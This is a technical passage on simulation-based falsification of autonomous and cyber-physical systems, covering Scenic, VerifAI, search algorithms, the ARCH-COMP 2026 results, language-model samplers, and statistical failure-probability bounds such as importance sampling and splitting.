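The original Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) describe the consequences in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*. Scenic could not put a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, because it treated their overlapping boxes as a collision. It also ignored objects that block the view, so it could label a car as visible when a building hid it. Version 3 uses precise three-dimensional shapes and traces rays to determine what is visible. It also accepts any LTL formula as a constraint, which reduced one rule about the order in which cars enter a junction from eight lines to one statement.

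Vin and colleagues used the new version to test a vacuum cleaner that had to clean more than a third of a room within 5 minutes. They varied the furniture, scattered up to 16 toys on the floor, and ran 25 simulations for each number of toys. The average robustness value fell as the number of toys increased, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 44% of runs. Many of these rooms had toys or the robot itself under a table, and the older version would have rejected them as impossible.

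Upgrading Scenic can also change what an existing program tests. Earlier versions required every object to be visible from the ego by default, though the programmer could turn this rule off. According to the release notes, Scenic 3.0 removed that default. The old default would have excluded any car that starts outside the ego's field of view and drives into it later, even though nothing in the program mentioned the restriction. Scenic 3.0 also corrected how gaps between objects are measured, so an old program may now place them at different distances. The latest release on the Python Package Index is Scenic 3.1.1.

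### Turning a pedal into a few numbers

Some inputs are curves over time. A driver can move the throttle at any moment, so there are infinitely many ways to press it over 50 seconds. Testers reduce the curve to its values at a few fixed times, called control points, and a rule for filling in the rest. In the automatic-transmission example, the throttle had seven control points and the brake had three, so the search varied ten numbers.

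Spacing the points evenly puts the throttle settings about 8.3 seconds apart and the brake settings 25 seconds apart. The simplest smooth rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines. If the throttle is uᵢ at time tᵢ and uᵢ₊₁ at time tᵢ₊₁, then between those times it is

u(t) = uᵢ + (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ)(t − tᵢ)/(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ).

A throttle of 100 at 16.7 seconds and 40 at 25 seconds therefore gives 76 at the 20th second. The requirement on the car's speed covers only the first 20 seconds, so only four of the throttle points and two of the brake points affect the result. A search wastes effort if it varies the other four points.

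The bigger problem is that this scheme rules out some failures. The brake setting follows straight lines between its values at 0, 25 and 50 seconds, so a car that is braking at the 10th second brakes throughout the first 25 seconds. No choice of the three values produces a one-second tap on the brake. If a gearbox fault appears only after such a tap, the search will never find it, however long it runs. The speed violation was easy to find because it needed only a fully open throttle.

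Adding points brings back the missing inputs but makes the search harder. One point per second would mean 51 numbers for each pedal, or 102 in all. Even if each number could take only ten values, the number of possible inputs would rise from 10^10 to 10^102. Holding each value constant until the next point allows sudden changes without adding numbers, though a real driver may be unable to move a pedal from 0 to 100 instantly. Repeating the search with a different number of points is a sensible way to check for failures that the first search missed.

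### How VerifAI connects the parts

A toolkit called VerifAI shows how these pieces fit into a working search. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) describe it in *VERIFAI*. The tester supplies the system, a simulator, a property and a feature space, which can be a Scenic program or a simple list of ranges. VerifAI then repeats these steps:

1. The sampler picks a point in the feature space. Some samplers ignore earlier results, while others use them to aim for a violation.
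2. The simulator builds the scene, runs the system in it and returns the run.
3. The monitor scores the run, usually with the robustness value of an MTL formula, and passes the score to the sampler.
4. If the run violates the property, VerifAI adds it to the error table, which has a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature.

VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, so the network and the controller can be any program that runs. The features it varies can describe the physical system and its starting state as well as the scenery. In one test, VerifAI varied the mass and length of a pole that a learned controller had to balance on a cart, together with the cart's starting position and angle. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 configurations.

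In the best-known example, a car has to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. It follows its lane until a neural network estimates that the cones are less than 15 metres away, then begins to change lanes. The specification requires it to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot when changing lanes. The researchers let VerifAI vary the position and angle of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test.

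VerifAI found a scene in which the broken-down vehicle was orange. The network detected this vehicle instead of the cones, so the car started its lane change too early, completed only part of it and crashed. The engineers can now check whether the network confuses other orange objects with cones. VerifAI found this failure only because someone had let the vehicle's colour vary, and running more simulations with a white vehicle might not have revealed it.

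A tester can also start from an accident and vary its details. In another experiment, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues wrote a Scenic program based on a real collision, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight through a junction. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden each car from the other. By varying the starting positions, the researchers could find how early a warning from a "smart intersection" would have to arrive to prevent the crash reliably.

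### How an environment model goes wrong

Narrow ranges and missing features both hide failures, but missing features are harder to notice. A reviewer can see that "0 to 40 mph" is too narrow, but nothing in the file shows that colour, glare or a dirty lens was left out. Accident reports and the system's own failures on the road are good sources of features to add, because they include factors that the people describing the environment did not think of.

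Making everything as broad as possible also lets in scenes that can't happen. If a tester varies the weather and the grip of the tyres independently, some simulations will combine heavy rain with the grip of a dry road, or July sun with the grip of ice. A crash in one of these may be caused by a fault in the model, not in the car. Constraints can remove such combinations, but a careless constraint also removes ones that can happen, as the rule about overlapping boxes did with the vacuum cleaner.

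Simulated images are another source of error. Scenic specifies where objects go and the simulator draws them, so a network may fail because a simulated cone looks odd rather than because of where it stands. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses a Scenic program as a search query to find labelled data that matches a scene. Engineers can then test the network on real images of the same situation, if the data contains any. Some developers replace the hand-built simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts what the camera will record next. A world model can produce more lifelike images, but its wrong predictions become part of the environment model.

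### Scenarios written by language models

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and regulations and crash reports describe hundreds of them in ordinary language. Several groups have therefore used language models to write the Scenic programs. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collects 123 descriptions from sources including United Nations vehicle regulations and US crash data. Its system splits each description into the road layout, the ego, the other objects and the restrictions, such as when the run should end. It then writes the code for each part in turn, looking up examples and documentation and taking account of the code already written.

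Of the 123 resulting programs, 94 (about 76%) compiled. The rate was 30% for a method that assembled stored pieces of code and 16% for one that looked up examples and then wrote the whole program at once. On a second measure, called framework accuracy, the system scored 58% and the other two methods scored about 11%.

A program that compiles may still not run. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, cite earlier work in which a small model trained on the task wrote programs that compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% of those that compiled produced a valid simulation. A compiled program can fail if, for example, it specifies a type of junction that the chosen map doesn't have.

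A valid simulation can also show the wrong event. If the regulation describes a car cutting in from the left and the program brings it in from the right, the compiler and the simulator will both accept the program. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark that used language models to turn collision reports into Scenic programs, found that most of the programs followed Scenic's rules closely. The remaining errors mainly involved complicated spatial relations and behaviour, which are often the details that caused the collision.

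Bauerfeind and colleagues compared automatic scores with ratings from 11 researchers in the field to find one that agrees with expert opinion. The best single measure was the number of characters that would have to change to turn the program into a reference version. Combining it with whether the program compiled gave a better ranking of the models. This method is useful for comparing models but not for checking a new scenario, which has no reference version. To check a new scenario, an engineer can sample a dozen scenes from the program, watch them and compare them with the original description. This takes a few minutes and also catches mistakes in programs that people wrote.

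## Searching for a counterexample by simulation

Once engineers have a formula and an environment model, they can search for a counterexample with a loop like VerifAI's, which proposes a situation, simulates it, scores it, and repeats until a robustness value is negative or the simulation budget runs out. Simulation is usually the slow part. Khandait and colleagues mention models that take hours per run. Researchers therefore compare tools by how many simulations they need. The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next situation.

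### Samplers that ignore the scores

Uniform random sampling picks each quantity independently within its range. If a fraction p of the search space fails, random sampling needs 1/p simulations on average to find a failure, so a fault that affects 5% of situations takes about 20. A fault that affects one situation in a thousand takes about 1,000, and a search of 1,500 simulations would miss it 22% of the time.

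The number of quantities doesn't appear in this calculation, but p tends to shrink fast when a failure needs several quantities to be extreme at once. The automatic-transmission car passes 120 within 20 seconds only if the throttle is almost fully open throughout. If each of four throttle settings had to be above 95 out of 100, random sampling would produce such a combination once in 160,000 tries, even before counting the brake.

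Random samples also leave clumps and gaps. A Halton sequence covers the space more evenly. It uses a fixed rule, with a different prime base for each quantity. The nth value is the number n written in that base, with its digits reversed and placed after the point. Base 2 gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, and base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9. For the braking car, the first four situations would be 20 mph at 20 metres, 10 mph at 40 metres, 30 mph at 6.7 metres and 5 mph at 26.7 metres.

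Halton sampling works well for mapping two or three features. With ten features, the last two use bases 23 and 29, and their values rise together for the first 22 points, so none of these points pairs a low value of one with a high value of the other. Scrambling the digits reduces this correlation.

### Samplers that learn from the scores

Simulated annealing starts from one situation and tries a nearby one. If the new value is lower, the search moves there. If it is higher by Δ, the search still moves with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls over time. A step that raises the value by 2 has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 4 and a 2% chance when T is 0.5. Accepting higher values early on lets the search escape a local minimum that is above zero. Annealing works well when simulations are fast, because it needs many of them, and when similar situations get similar values.

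The cross-entropy method draws a batch of situations from a probability distribution, keeps those with the lowest scores and refits the distribution to them. Suppose the only feature is the gap to the stalled car in the Scenic program, which ranges from 10 to 60 metres. The search first draws eight gaps from a normal distribution with a mean of 35 metres and a standard deviation of 12 metres. The scores in this example are invented.

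| Gap (m) | 18 | 23 | 30 | 36 | 41 | 44 | 47 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | 8.8 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The three lowest values came from 44, 47 and 53 metres. Their mean is 48 and their standard deviation is √((16 + 1 + 25)/3) ≈ 3.7, so these become the new settings. About 95% of the first batch would fall between 11 and 59 metres, and about 95% of the second between 40.5 and 55.5. If the car also fails at 15 metres, the search will almost certainly miss it, because 15 is nearly nine standard deviations from the new mean. A common precaution is to move the settings only part of the way. Going halfway gives a mean of 41.5 and a standard deviation of 7.9. Restarting from scratch is even safer.

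CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also draws batches and shifts towards the best samples, but it learns how the quantities vary together. If the car crashes only when a high speed coincides with a short gap, CMA-ES learns to sample high speeds together with short gaps. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every robustness value by 60 doesn't affect the search, whereas annealing would need a new temperature. It doesn't solve the scale problem, though, because one signal can still hide another before the scores are ranked. ForeSee uses CMA-ES as its only optimiser because it outperformed the others its developers tried.

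Bayesian optimisation needs fewer simulations. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For any untried situation, the model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ, which grows with distance from the situations already simulated. A common rule is to simulate the situation with the lowest μ − 2σ next. This value is 2 for a situation with a prediction of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5, and −1 for one with a prediction of 8 and an uncertainty of 4.5. The second is simulated first because it could plausibly be a counterexample. The time needed to fit the model grows roughly with the cube of the number of samples, so the method is most useful when each simulation takes minutes or hours and the search has perhaps a dozen variables. If a simulation takes a fraction of a second, CMA-ES or plain random sampling may find a counterexample sooner.

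### Searching a cheaper model

Bayesian optimisation learns how inputs affect the score. Other tools learn a surrogate model of the system itself and search that.

ARIsTEO starts by running the real system and fitting a simple formula to the recording. In the competition, its developers used a form that predicts the next output from the last two outputs and two earlier inputs:

y(t) = a₁y(t−1) + a₂y(t−2) + b₁u(t−2) + b₂u(t−3).

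Here, y is the output, u is the input and t counts time steps. An ordinary sampler then looks for an input that makes this formula fail, which takes almost no computation because the formula is so quick to run. ARIsTEO simulates the real system on any such input. If the real system fails too, the search ends. Otherwise, ARIsTEO adds the new recording to the data, refits the formula and tries again.

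*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) introduces FlexiFal, which can train a decision tree as a surrogate that predicts the robustness value directly from the inputs, without predicting the whole run. Each leaf of the tree covers a set of input ranges, such as "throttle above 80 and brake below 20", so FlexiFal simulates inputs from the leaf with the lowest predicted robustness. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) searches using proxies that are small programs implementing linear controllers.

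*Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models* (Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2024) presents FReaK, which builds a linear surrogate of a nonlinear system by adding extra quantities to its state. Suppose a system follows x′ = 0.9x and y′ = 0.5y + x², where x′ and y′ are the values at the next step. The x² term makes the system nonlinear. Adding z = x² as a third quantity gives the rules x′ = 0.9x, y′ = 0.5y + z and z′ = 0.81z, which are all linear. Few real systems can be made exactly linear this way, so FReaK uses up to 20 generic extra quantities and fits the linear rules to simulations.

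The reachable set of a linear model is efficient to compute. FReaK combines this set with the STL formula in an optimisation problem and solves for the run in the set with the lowest robustness value. It then simulates that run's input on the real system and, if the requirement holds, refits the model with the new data. This takes very few simulations but a lot of computation between them. The optimisation problem contains binary variables, and the time to solve it can grow exponentially with their number, as Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*.

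FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine instead. For the automatic-transmission car, it allows three throttle settings (0, 50 and 100) and two brake settings (0 and 325), and chooses a new pair every 2 seconds. From the car's responses, it learns a Mealy machine, a set of states in which each input leads to a next state and produces an output. A model checker then searches the machine exhaustively for a violation, and FalCAuN tests any violation found on the real system. Engineers can reuse one machine for many requirements, which makes the effort of learning it easier to justify. However, FalCAuN can't handle a formula with a window of 0.05 seconds unless it chooses inputs that often, and checking only at intervals can produce counterexamples that don't violate the requirement when the full signal is checked.

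### Choosing the input during the run

The samplers described so far fix the whole input before the simulation starts. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, can choose the input during the run. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an early version. At each step, the program observes the system's current output, picks the next input and receives a reward. After the run, the tool checks the formula and returns the input if the run violates it. Otherwise, the program starts another run with what it has learned. Choosing the input step by step is useful when the right input depends on what the system has just done, for example when a violation requires lifting off the throttle immediately after a gear change.

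A robustness value for the whole run is computed only at the end, so it doesn't show which step helped bring about a violation. CRLFal, which first entered the competition in 2026, gives a reward at every step based on how much the system's behaviour at that moment contributes towards a violation. It trains two networks, one that proposes inputs and one that estimates future rewards.

### Following the gradient

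If engineers can see inside the system, they can calculate which change in the input would lower the robustness value. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, do this for control systems that contain neural networks. They need only a linear approximation of the closed loop at points along a run, which common engineering software can provide:

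dx/dt ≈ A(t)x + B(t)w.

Here x is the state, including the network's memory, and w is the input. The robustness value comes from one critical time t\*, when the state is closest to a point z\* that would violate the requirement. The method tries to reduce ½‖x(t\*) − z\*‖². It sets λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z\* and integrates dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ backwards from t\*. It then changes the input at each time t in proportion to −B(t)ᵀλ(t). One simulation and one backward pass therefore improve the whole input curve, without control points.

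Yaghoubi and Fainekos tried this on the steam condenser that the competition also uses, with the same pressure requirement. The input is a steam flow that may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. Starting from a constant flow of 4, the gradient steps cut the robustness value from 0.206 to 0.0003 and then stopped just short of a failure. Runs from two other starting points ended the same way. They then combined the gradient with a sampler, which supplied new starting points, and gave each method 50 attempts of up to 60 seconds.

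| Method | Attempts that found a counterexample | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 87 |
| Simulated annealing with gradient steps | 50 of 50 | 62 |

The method needs networks with smooth activation functions and a simulator that gives access to the linear approximations. If a simulator provides no gradients, engineers can learn a model that does, as in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026).

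### Looking for perception errors only where they matter

None of these samplers could search the raw pictures of the braking car. Dreossi and colleagues split the problem into two smaller searches, an approach they call compositional falsification.

The first search uses no pictures. It replaces the camera's network with two imaginary ones, one always right and one always wrong, and checks which starting speeds and distances lead to a crash with each.

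| With a perfect network | With an always-wrong network | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| crash | crash | Better perception wouldn't help. |
| no crash | no crash | The network's errors are harmless here. |
| no crash | crash | An error could cause the crash. |

The situations in the last row form the "region of uncertainty". The second search covers only this region and runs the network without simulating the car. It systematically samples values of a few picture features, such as the obstacle's position, to find the network's mistakes. It then tests each mistake in the car simulation. If the car crashes, the researchers have a counterexample for the whole system. If not, they update the region and continue.

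Among the earlier results, the 27 mph crash belongs in the region because the network's error caused it. The picture that Inception-v3 misread at close range falls outside the region, so a tester who follows this method wouldn't spend time on it.

A network that detects the obstacle, loses it and detects it again could make the controller behave in ways that neither of the two imaginary networks, one perfect and one always wrong, would. The first search also works by sampling, so it finds the edges of the region only approximately. A sensible tester would therefore run some simulations outside the region.

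### The 2026 competition

Khandait and colleagues report how eight tools and a uniform random sampler performed in the 2026 falsification category of ARCH-COMP. The models are the automatic-transmission car, an engine's fuel control, the magnet with its neural controller, the line of five cars, the fighter aircraft, the steam condenser, the pacemaker and five synthetic models that a program generated to be falsifiable. Each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. In one input format, the entrants chose the shape of the input curves, and in the other, the rules fixed it, mostly as a series of constant steps.

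The table shows six of the requirements under the fixed format. Each entry is the average number of simulations in the trials that found a counterexample. If fewer than ten trials found one, the number that did is in brackets. ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimisation.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s (AT1) | none | none | 31 | 473 (8) | 1 | 1,132 (5) |
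| Engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 19 | 22 | 21 | 52 (7) | 1 | 14 |
| After a shift into fourth gear, no change for 2.5 s | 48 | 31 | 23 | 40 | 161 | 37 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed below 50 for 8 s | 472 | 982 (4) | 53 | 252 | 317 (9) | 782 (6) |
| Five cars: if the first gap stays wide, so does the last soon after | 37 | 33 | 5 | 52 | 251 (7) | 32 |
| Pacemaker: between 8 and 15 paces in 10 s | 576 (6) | 784 (7) | not entered | none | 5 | 201 |

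Random sampling does surprisingly well. Excluding the synthetic models, it found a counterexample in all ten trials for 15 of the 24 requirements. On nine of those 15, it needed fewer simulations on average than ATheNA, an annealing tool whose developers had studied each model and written hints for the search. ConBO-LS simulates 100 initial points before it starts optimising, so where the table shows that it needed 14 or 37 simulations, it had probably found the failure before optimisation began. A specialised tool gains little on requirements like these, so a tester should try random sampling first.

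The results change when failures are rare. Random sampling never found a violation of the 120 speed limit in 15,000 simulations. ATheNA also failed in all ten trials, even though it was given the solution as a hint (keep the throttle high and the brake low), presumably because annealing rarely lands exactly in a corner of the search space. CRLFal was the most consistent. It was tested on 16 requirements with a self-imposed limit of 100 simulations and succeeded in every trial on 15 of them, never averaging more than 54 simulations. Its reported results don't cover the other models. ARIsTEO did worse than random sampling on the requirement in the fourth row, possibly because its linear formula poorly approximates a car that changes gear.

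The shape of the input can matter more than the choice of sampler. One requirement is that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. ConBO-LS never found a violation with free-form inputs, for which its developers used smooth curves. With step inputs, it found one in every trial, after 10 simulations on average. Switching to steps also raised the number of successful trials for random sampling from one to ten. A tester whose search finds nothing should therefore try a different kind of input before running more simulations.

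Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner, and these comparisons need some care. The averages leave out trials that found no counterexample, so a tool that finds only the easy ones looks fast. ConBO-LS shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements of a model, and its figures are carried over from 2025.

FReaK also didn't take part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, using free-form inputs, it found a violation of the speed limit in every trial, after 4.8 simulations on average. It also falsified the steam condenser's requirement in all ten trials. No tool did that in 2026, although the gradient method had done it eight years earlier. A reader who saw only the 2026 results could easily conclude that the condenser was safe.

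### Language models as samplers

GLLMPro, the other newcomer, uses a language model to choose the inputs. It sends GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores so far, and GPT-5 returns up to eight suggestions. A filter removes suggestions that break the rules or repeat earlier ones, and the removed suggestions don't count towards the budget.

GLLMPro found violations of the speed limit and the engine-speed limit on the first simulation in all ten trials. It also performed far better on the pacemaker, and on a looser version of the magnet's requirement it succeeded in ten trials, compared with four for random sampling. But it needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling for the fourth-gear requirement, and it failed in three trials on the nested requirement for the five cars, while random sampling never failed. A language model can predict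 that opening the throttle makes a car go faster, but such knowledge helps less when a failure depends on exact timing.

LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues released in September 2026, is a similar tool with more detailed prompts. It requests one input at a time and includes the ten most recent attempts. The researchers built the prompt up in four stages:

1. The first prompt gives the range of each input number and the robustness values of earlier attempts, but no names and no formula.
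2. The second adds the formula and the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "speed".
3. The third adds the values of the output signals at several times in each earlier run.
4. The fourth adds the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value. In the near miss described earlier, it notes that the score came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

They compared the four prompts using GPT-5 nano, a small model, with ten trials per requirement and at most 100 simulations per trial. The entries have the same form as in the table above.

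| Requirement | Numbers only | With names and formula | With output values | With critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed below 35 for 4 s | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| Five cars: last gap at most 40 | 11.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Five cars: if the first gap stays wide, so does the last soon after | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |

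Names are enough for the simple limits. The output values and critical time help with the second requirement, where the model has to balance two signals because the car must gain speed without revving the engine. The extra information made results worse on the last requirement, possibly because the names led the model to a plausible but wrong strategy.

For the main comparison, the researchers ran LLM-Falsifier with GPT-5 mini and the full prompt. They ranked it against the 2025 competition entries by number of successful trials, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties. Among the 2025 entries, FReaK had the best result on 20 of the 21. On six requirements, LLM-Falsifier succeeded on the first simulation in every trial.

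The language model found no counterexample in four cases: two of the gear-change requirements, the looser magnet requirement and the steam condenser. The gear takes only whole-number values, so the robustness value stays flat over large areas and gives the model little to guide its search. On the stricter magnet requirement, the model succeeded in one trial out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten, after 39 simulations on average. The cap of 100 simulations, set to save money, may have prevented some successes, since the competition tools were allowed 1,500. The method is also slow, taking about 82 seconds per attempt on the automatic-transmission car, so it makes sense mainly when the simulations themselves take a long time to run. The researchers suggest using a language model for the early guesses and a numerical optimiser to refine them.

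### Could the models have seen the answers?

All of these benchmarks are public. The automatic-transmission requirements date from about 2015, and the competition has published reports since 2017. Recent reports include ATheNA's hints for each requirement, including the one about high throttle and low brake. All of this may be in the training data of a language model trained on text from the web.

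Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the one-shot successes to the signal names and the model's ability to reason about them. They don't discuss whether the model had already seen the benchmarks. In support, they quote an open-source model's reasoning about the speed limit: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." A model could reach this common-sense conclusion without having seen the benchmark. They warn that the quoted reasoning comes from a different model than the one that produced their main results.

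Their comparison of prompts doesn't show whether the names prompted reasoning or memory. Removing the names raised the average number of simulations for the speed limit from 1.4 to 25.2, but that would happen in either case. Even the prompt without names lists seven inputs from 0 to 100 and three from 0 to 325, an unusual combination that a model might recognise.

One result is evidence against both explanations. On a third magnet requirement, GPT-5 nano had no names or formula, only the permitted range to reason from, yet it found a counterexample on the first simulation in all ten trials. FReaK had needed 192 simulations on average. The most likely explanation is that language models tend to start with round numbers, midpoints or extremes, and one of these happens to work. Testers can try such values themselves before running any search.

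The failures also suggest that LLM-Falsifier relied little on memory. It failed in every trial on the first-gear requirement, even though the published hint gives specific inputs (throttle near 35, then 0, then 50, and hard braking). This is weak evidence, since the hint may not work with the smooth input curves that LLM-Falsifier used.

A better test would use an unpublished system, or the same car with the signals renamed, the ranges rescaled and the limits changed. If the one-shot successes persisted, memory would be unlikely to explain them. Whether memory explains them matters to someone choosing a tool for an unpublished system, who can't yet find out from results on public benchmarks. It doesn't matter to an engineer who already has a counterexample, because the simulator confirms it either way.

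## Drawing conclusions when no failure is found

When a search ends without a counterexample, the engineer has a list of runs that passed. The conclusions the engineer can draw from them depend on how the tool chose the runs. The simplest case is independent random draws from the operating distribution, which describes how often each situation comes up in actual use.

### The bound from a clean record

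Let p be the unknown probability that one such run violates the specification. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the engineer rules out every p that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 1,500 runs, the budget for one trial in the falsification competition, produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is about 0.2%. For a large number n of runs without failure, the bound is close to 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million such runs. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for k failures, which sets the bound at the largest failure probability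 p that still leaves a 5% chance of k or fewer failures. One failure in 1,500 runs raises the bound to 0.32%.

The 95% means that if engineers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be at or above the true p in at least 95% of the repeats. Runs from before a repair don't count, because they tested a different system.

### Runs chosen in other ways

The formula doesn't apply to runs that an optimiser chose. Annealing stays close to earlier situations, so thousands of ATheNA's 15,000 unsuccessful attempts to break the 120 speed limit may have tested nearly the same thing. The formula would still give a bound of 0.02%, yet CRLFal broke the limit easily. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) describe what to conclude when such a tool finds nothing as an open question.

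The 15,000 runs of uniform random sampling didn't break the limit either. These runs were independent, so the bound of 0.02% is valid for them, but only for pedal settings drawn uniformly from their ranges. Drivers joining a motorway may hold the throttle fully open for 20 seconds. If one drive in a hundred includes this, and the car then passes 120, the failure rate in use is 1%, 50 times the bound.

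If no situation is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing. A bound from testing then also gives a bound for use, but engineers rarely know r. The starting distribution can have a large effect. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that a car on a track had an extremely high error probability on a counterclockwise loop if it usually started on the right-hand side. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes.

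### Importance sampling

Estimating a small failure probability p by plain random sampling takes many runs. With n runs, the relative error is about 1/√(np), so at a failure rate of 0.001, reducing the error to 1% takes ten million runs, as *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) notes. For *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), researchers ran about 800 million simulations of a car at a junction over three weeks and collected 5,020 failures, or roughly six per million.

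Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulations and then corrects for having done so. Let P(θ) be the probability of situation θ in use. The engineer draws N situations from a different distribution Q(θ), called the proposal, and gives each one the weight w(θ) = P(θ)/Q(θ). The estimate of the failure probability is

(1/N) × the sum of w(θ) over the runs that fail.

The importance-sampling estimate is right on average because if the sampling distribution Q makes a situation 500 times as common as it is in use, that situation gets a weight of 1/500. This holds as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every failure that can happen in use.

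Suppose one drive in 1,000 is foggy, and a car fails on one foggy drive in five and never in clear weather. The true failure rate is 0.0002, and 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failure. An engineer instead draws half the runs from foggy drives alone and half from ordinary driving. Each foggy run then has a weight of about 0.002, and each clear run has a weight of 2. About 500 runs are foggy and about 100 of them fail, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002.

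Mixing in ordinary driving keeps every weight at or below 2. A proposal with almost no clear weather would give runs in clear weather very large weights, and a single failure among them would dominate the estimate.

The formula for clean records doesn't fit weighted runs, so Dietrich and colleagues derive another. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

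where Z is the estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. They tested it on a car that must brake behind another. A simplified model had declared a set of starting states safe on the assumption that the car could brake at 8 m/s², and the simulation allowed only 3 m/s². The gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for plain sampling. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many runs instead of a hundred.

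However, the new bound is worse than the simple one if no run fails. Z and V are then zero, but the last term remains. With 1,500 runs, a maximum weight of 2 and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.1%, over five times the 0.2% from plain sampling. Importance sampling helps when the engineer already knows roughly where the failures are, for example from an earlier falsification run.

Finding a good proposal is harder when random disturbances act at every moment of a run. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the system's current state. In a test where a controller must keep a pendulum upright, the trained network pushed the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning. The resulting samples included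 falls to both sides, while the pendulum stayed up in all 200 ordinary runs plotted for comparison.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting breaks one rare event into several commoner ones. For the braking car, an engineer could set levels at gaps of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 metres to the obstacle:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs with random sensor noise and count those whose gap falls to 10 metres. Save the simulator's complete state at the moment each one gets there.
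2. Start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, with fresh noise, and count those that reach 5 metres.
3. Repeat for each remaining level.
4. Multiply the fractions that succeeded.

If a tenth of the runs succeed at each of the five levels, 5,000 partial runs give an estimated failure probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Plain sampling would need 100,000 full runs, on average, to produce one failure.

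The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, and the rest of the run must involve randomness, or every restart would repeat the same outcome. Where the starting situation fully determines the run, subset simulation makes small random changes to situations that reached the latest level and keeps those that still reach it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) also describes an adaptive form of splitting that sets the levels from the runs. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) uses the STL robustness value for the levels and reports better results than plain or importance sampling on several driving requirements.

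Splitting works poorly when failures give no warning. If the camera's network stops detecting a pedestrian only at the last moment, a run that is about to fail looks like any other, and the early levels select the wrong runs. Developers interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said they already use similar techniques and named the large number of variables in a scenario as a key limitation.

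### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances, such as sensor errors or gusts of wind, at each step of the run. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the program learns to cause a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. With normally distributed noise, for example, five errors of one standard deviation are about 22,000 times as likely as one error of five standard deviations and four of zero. If both sequences cause a crash, the program should learn to choose the five small errors.

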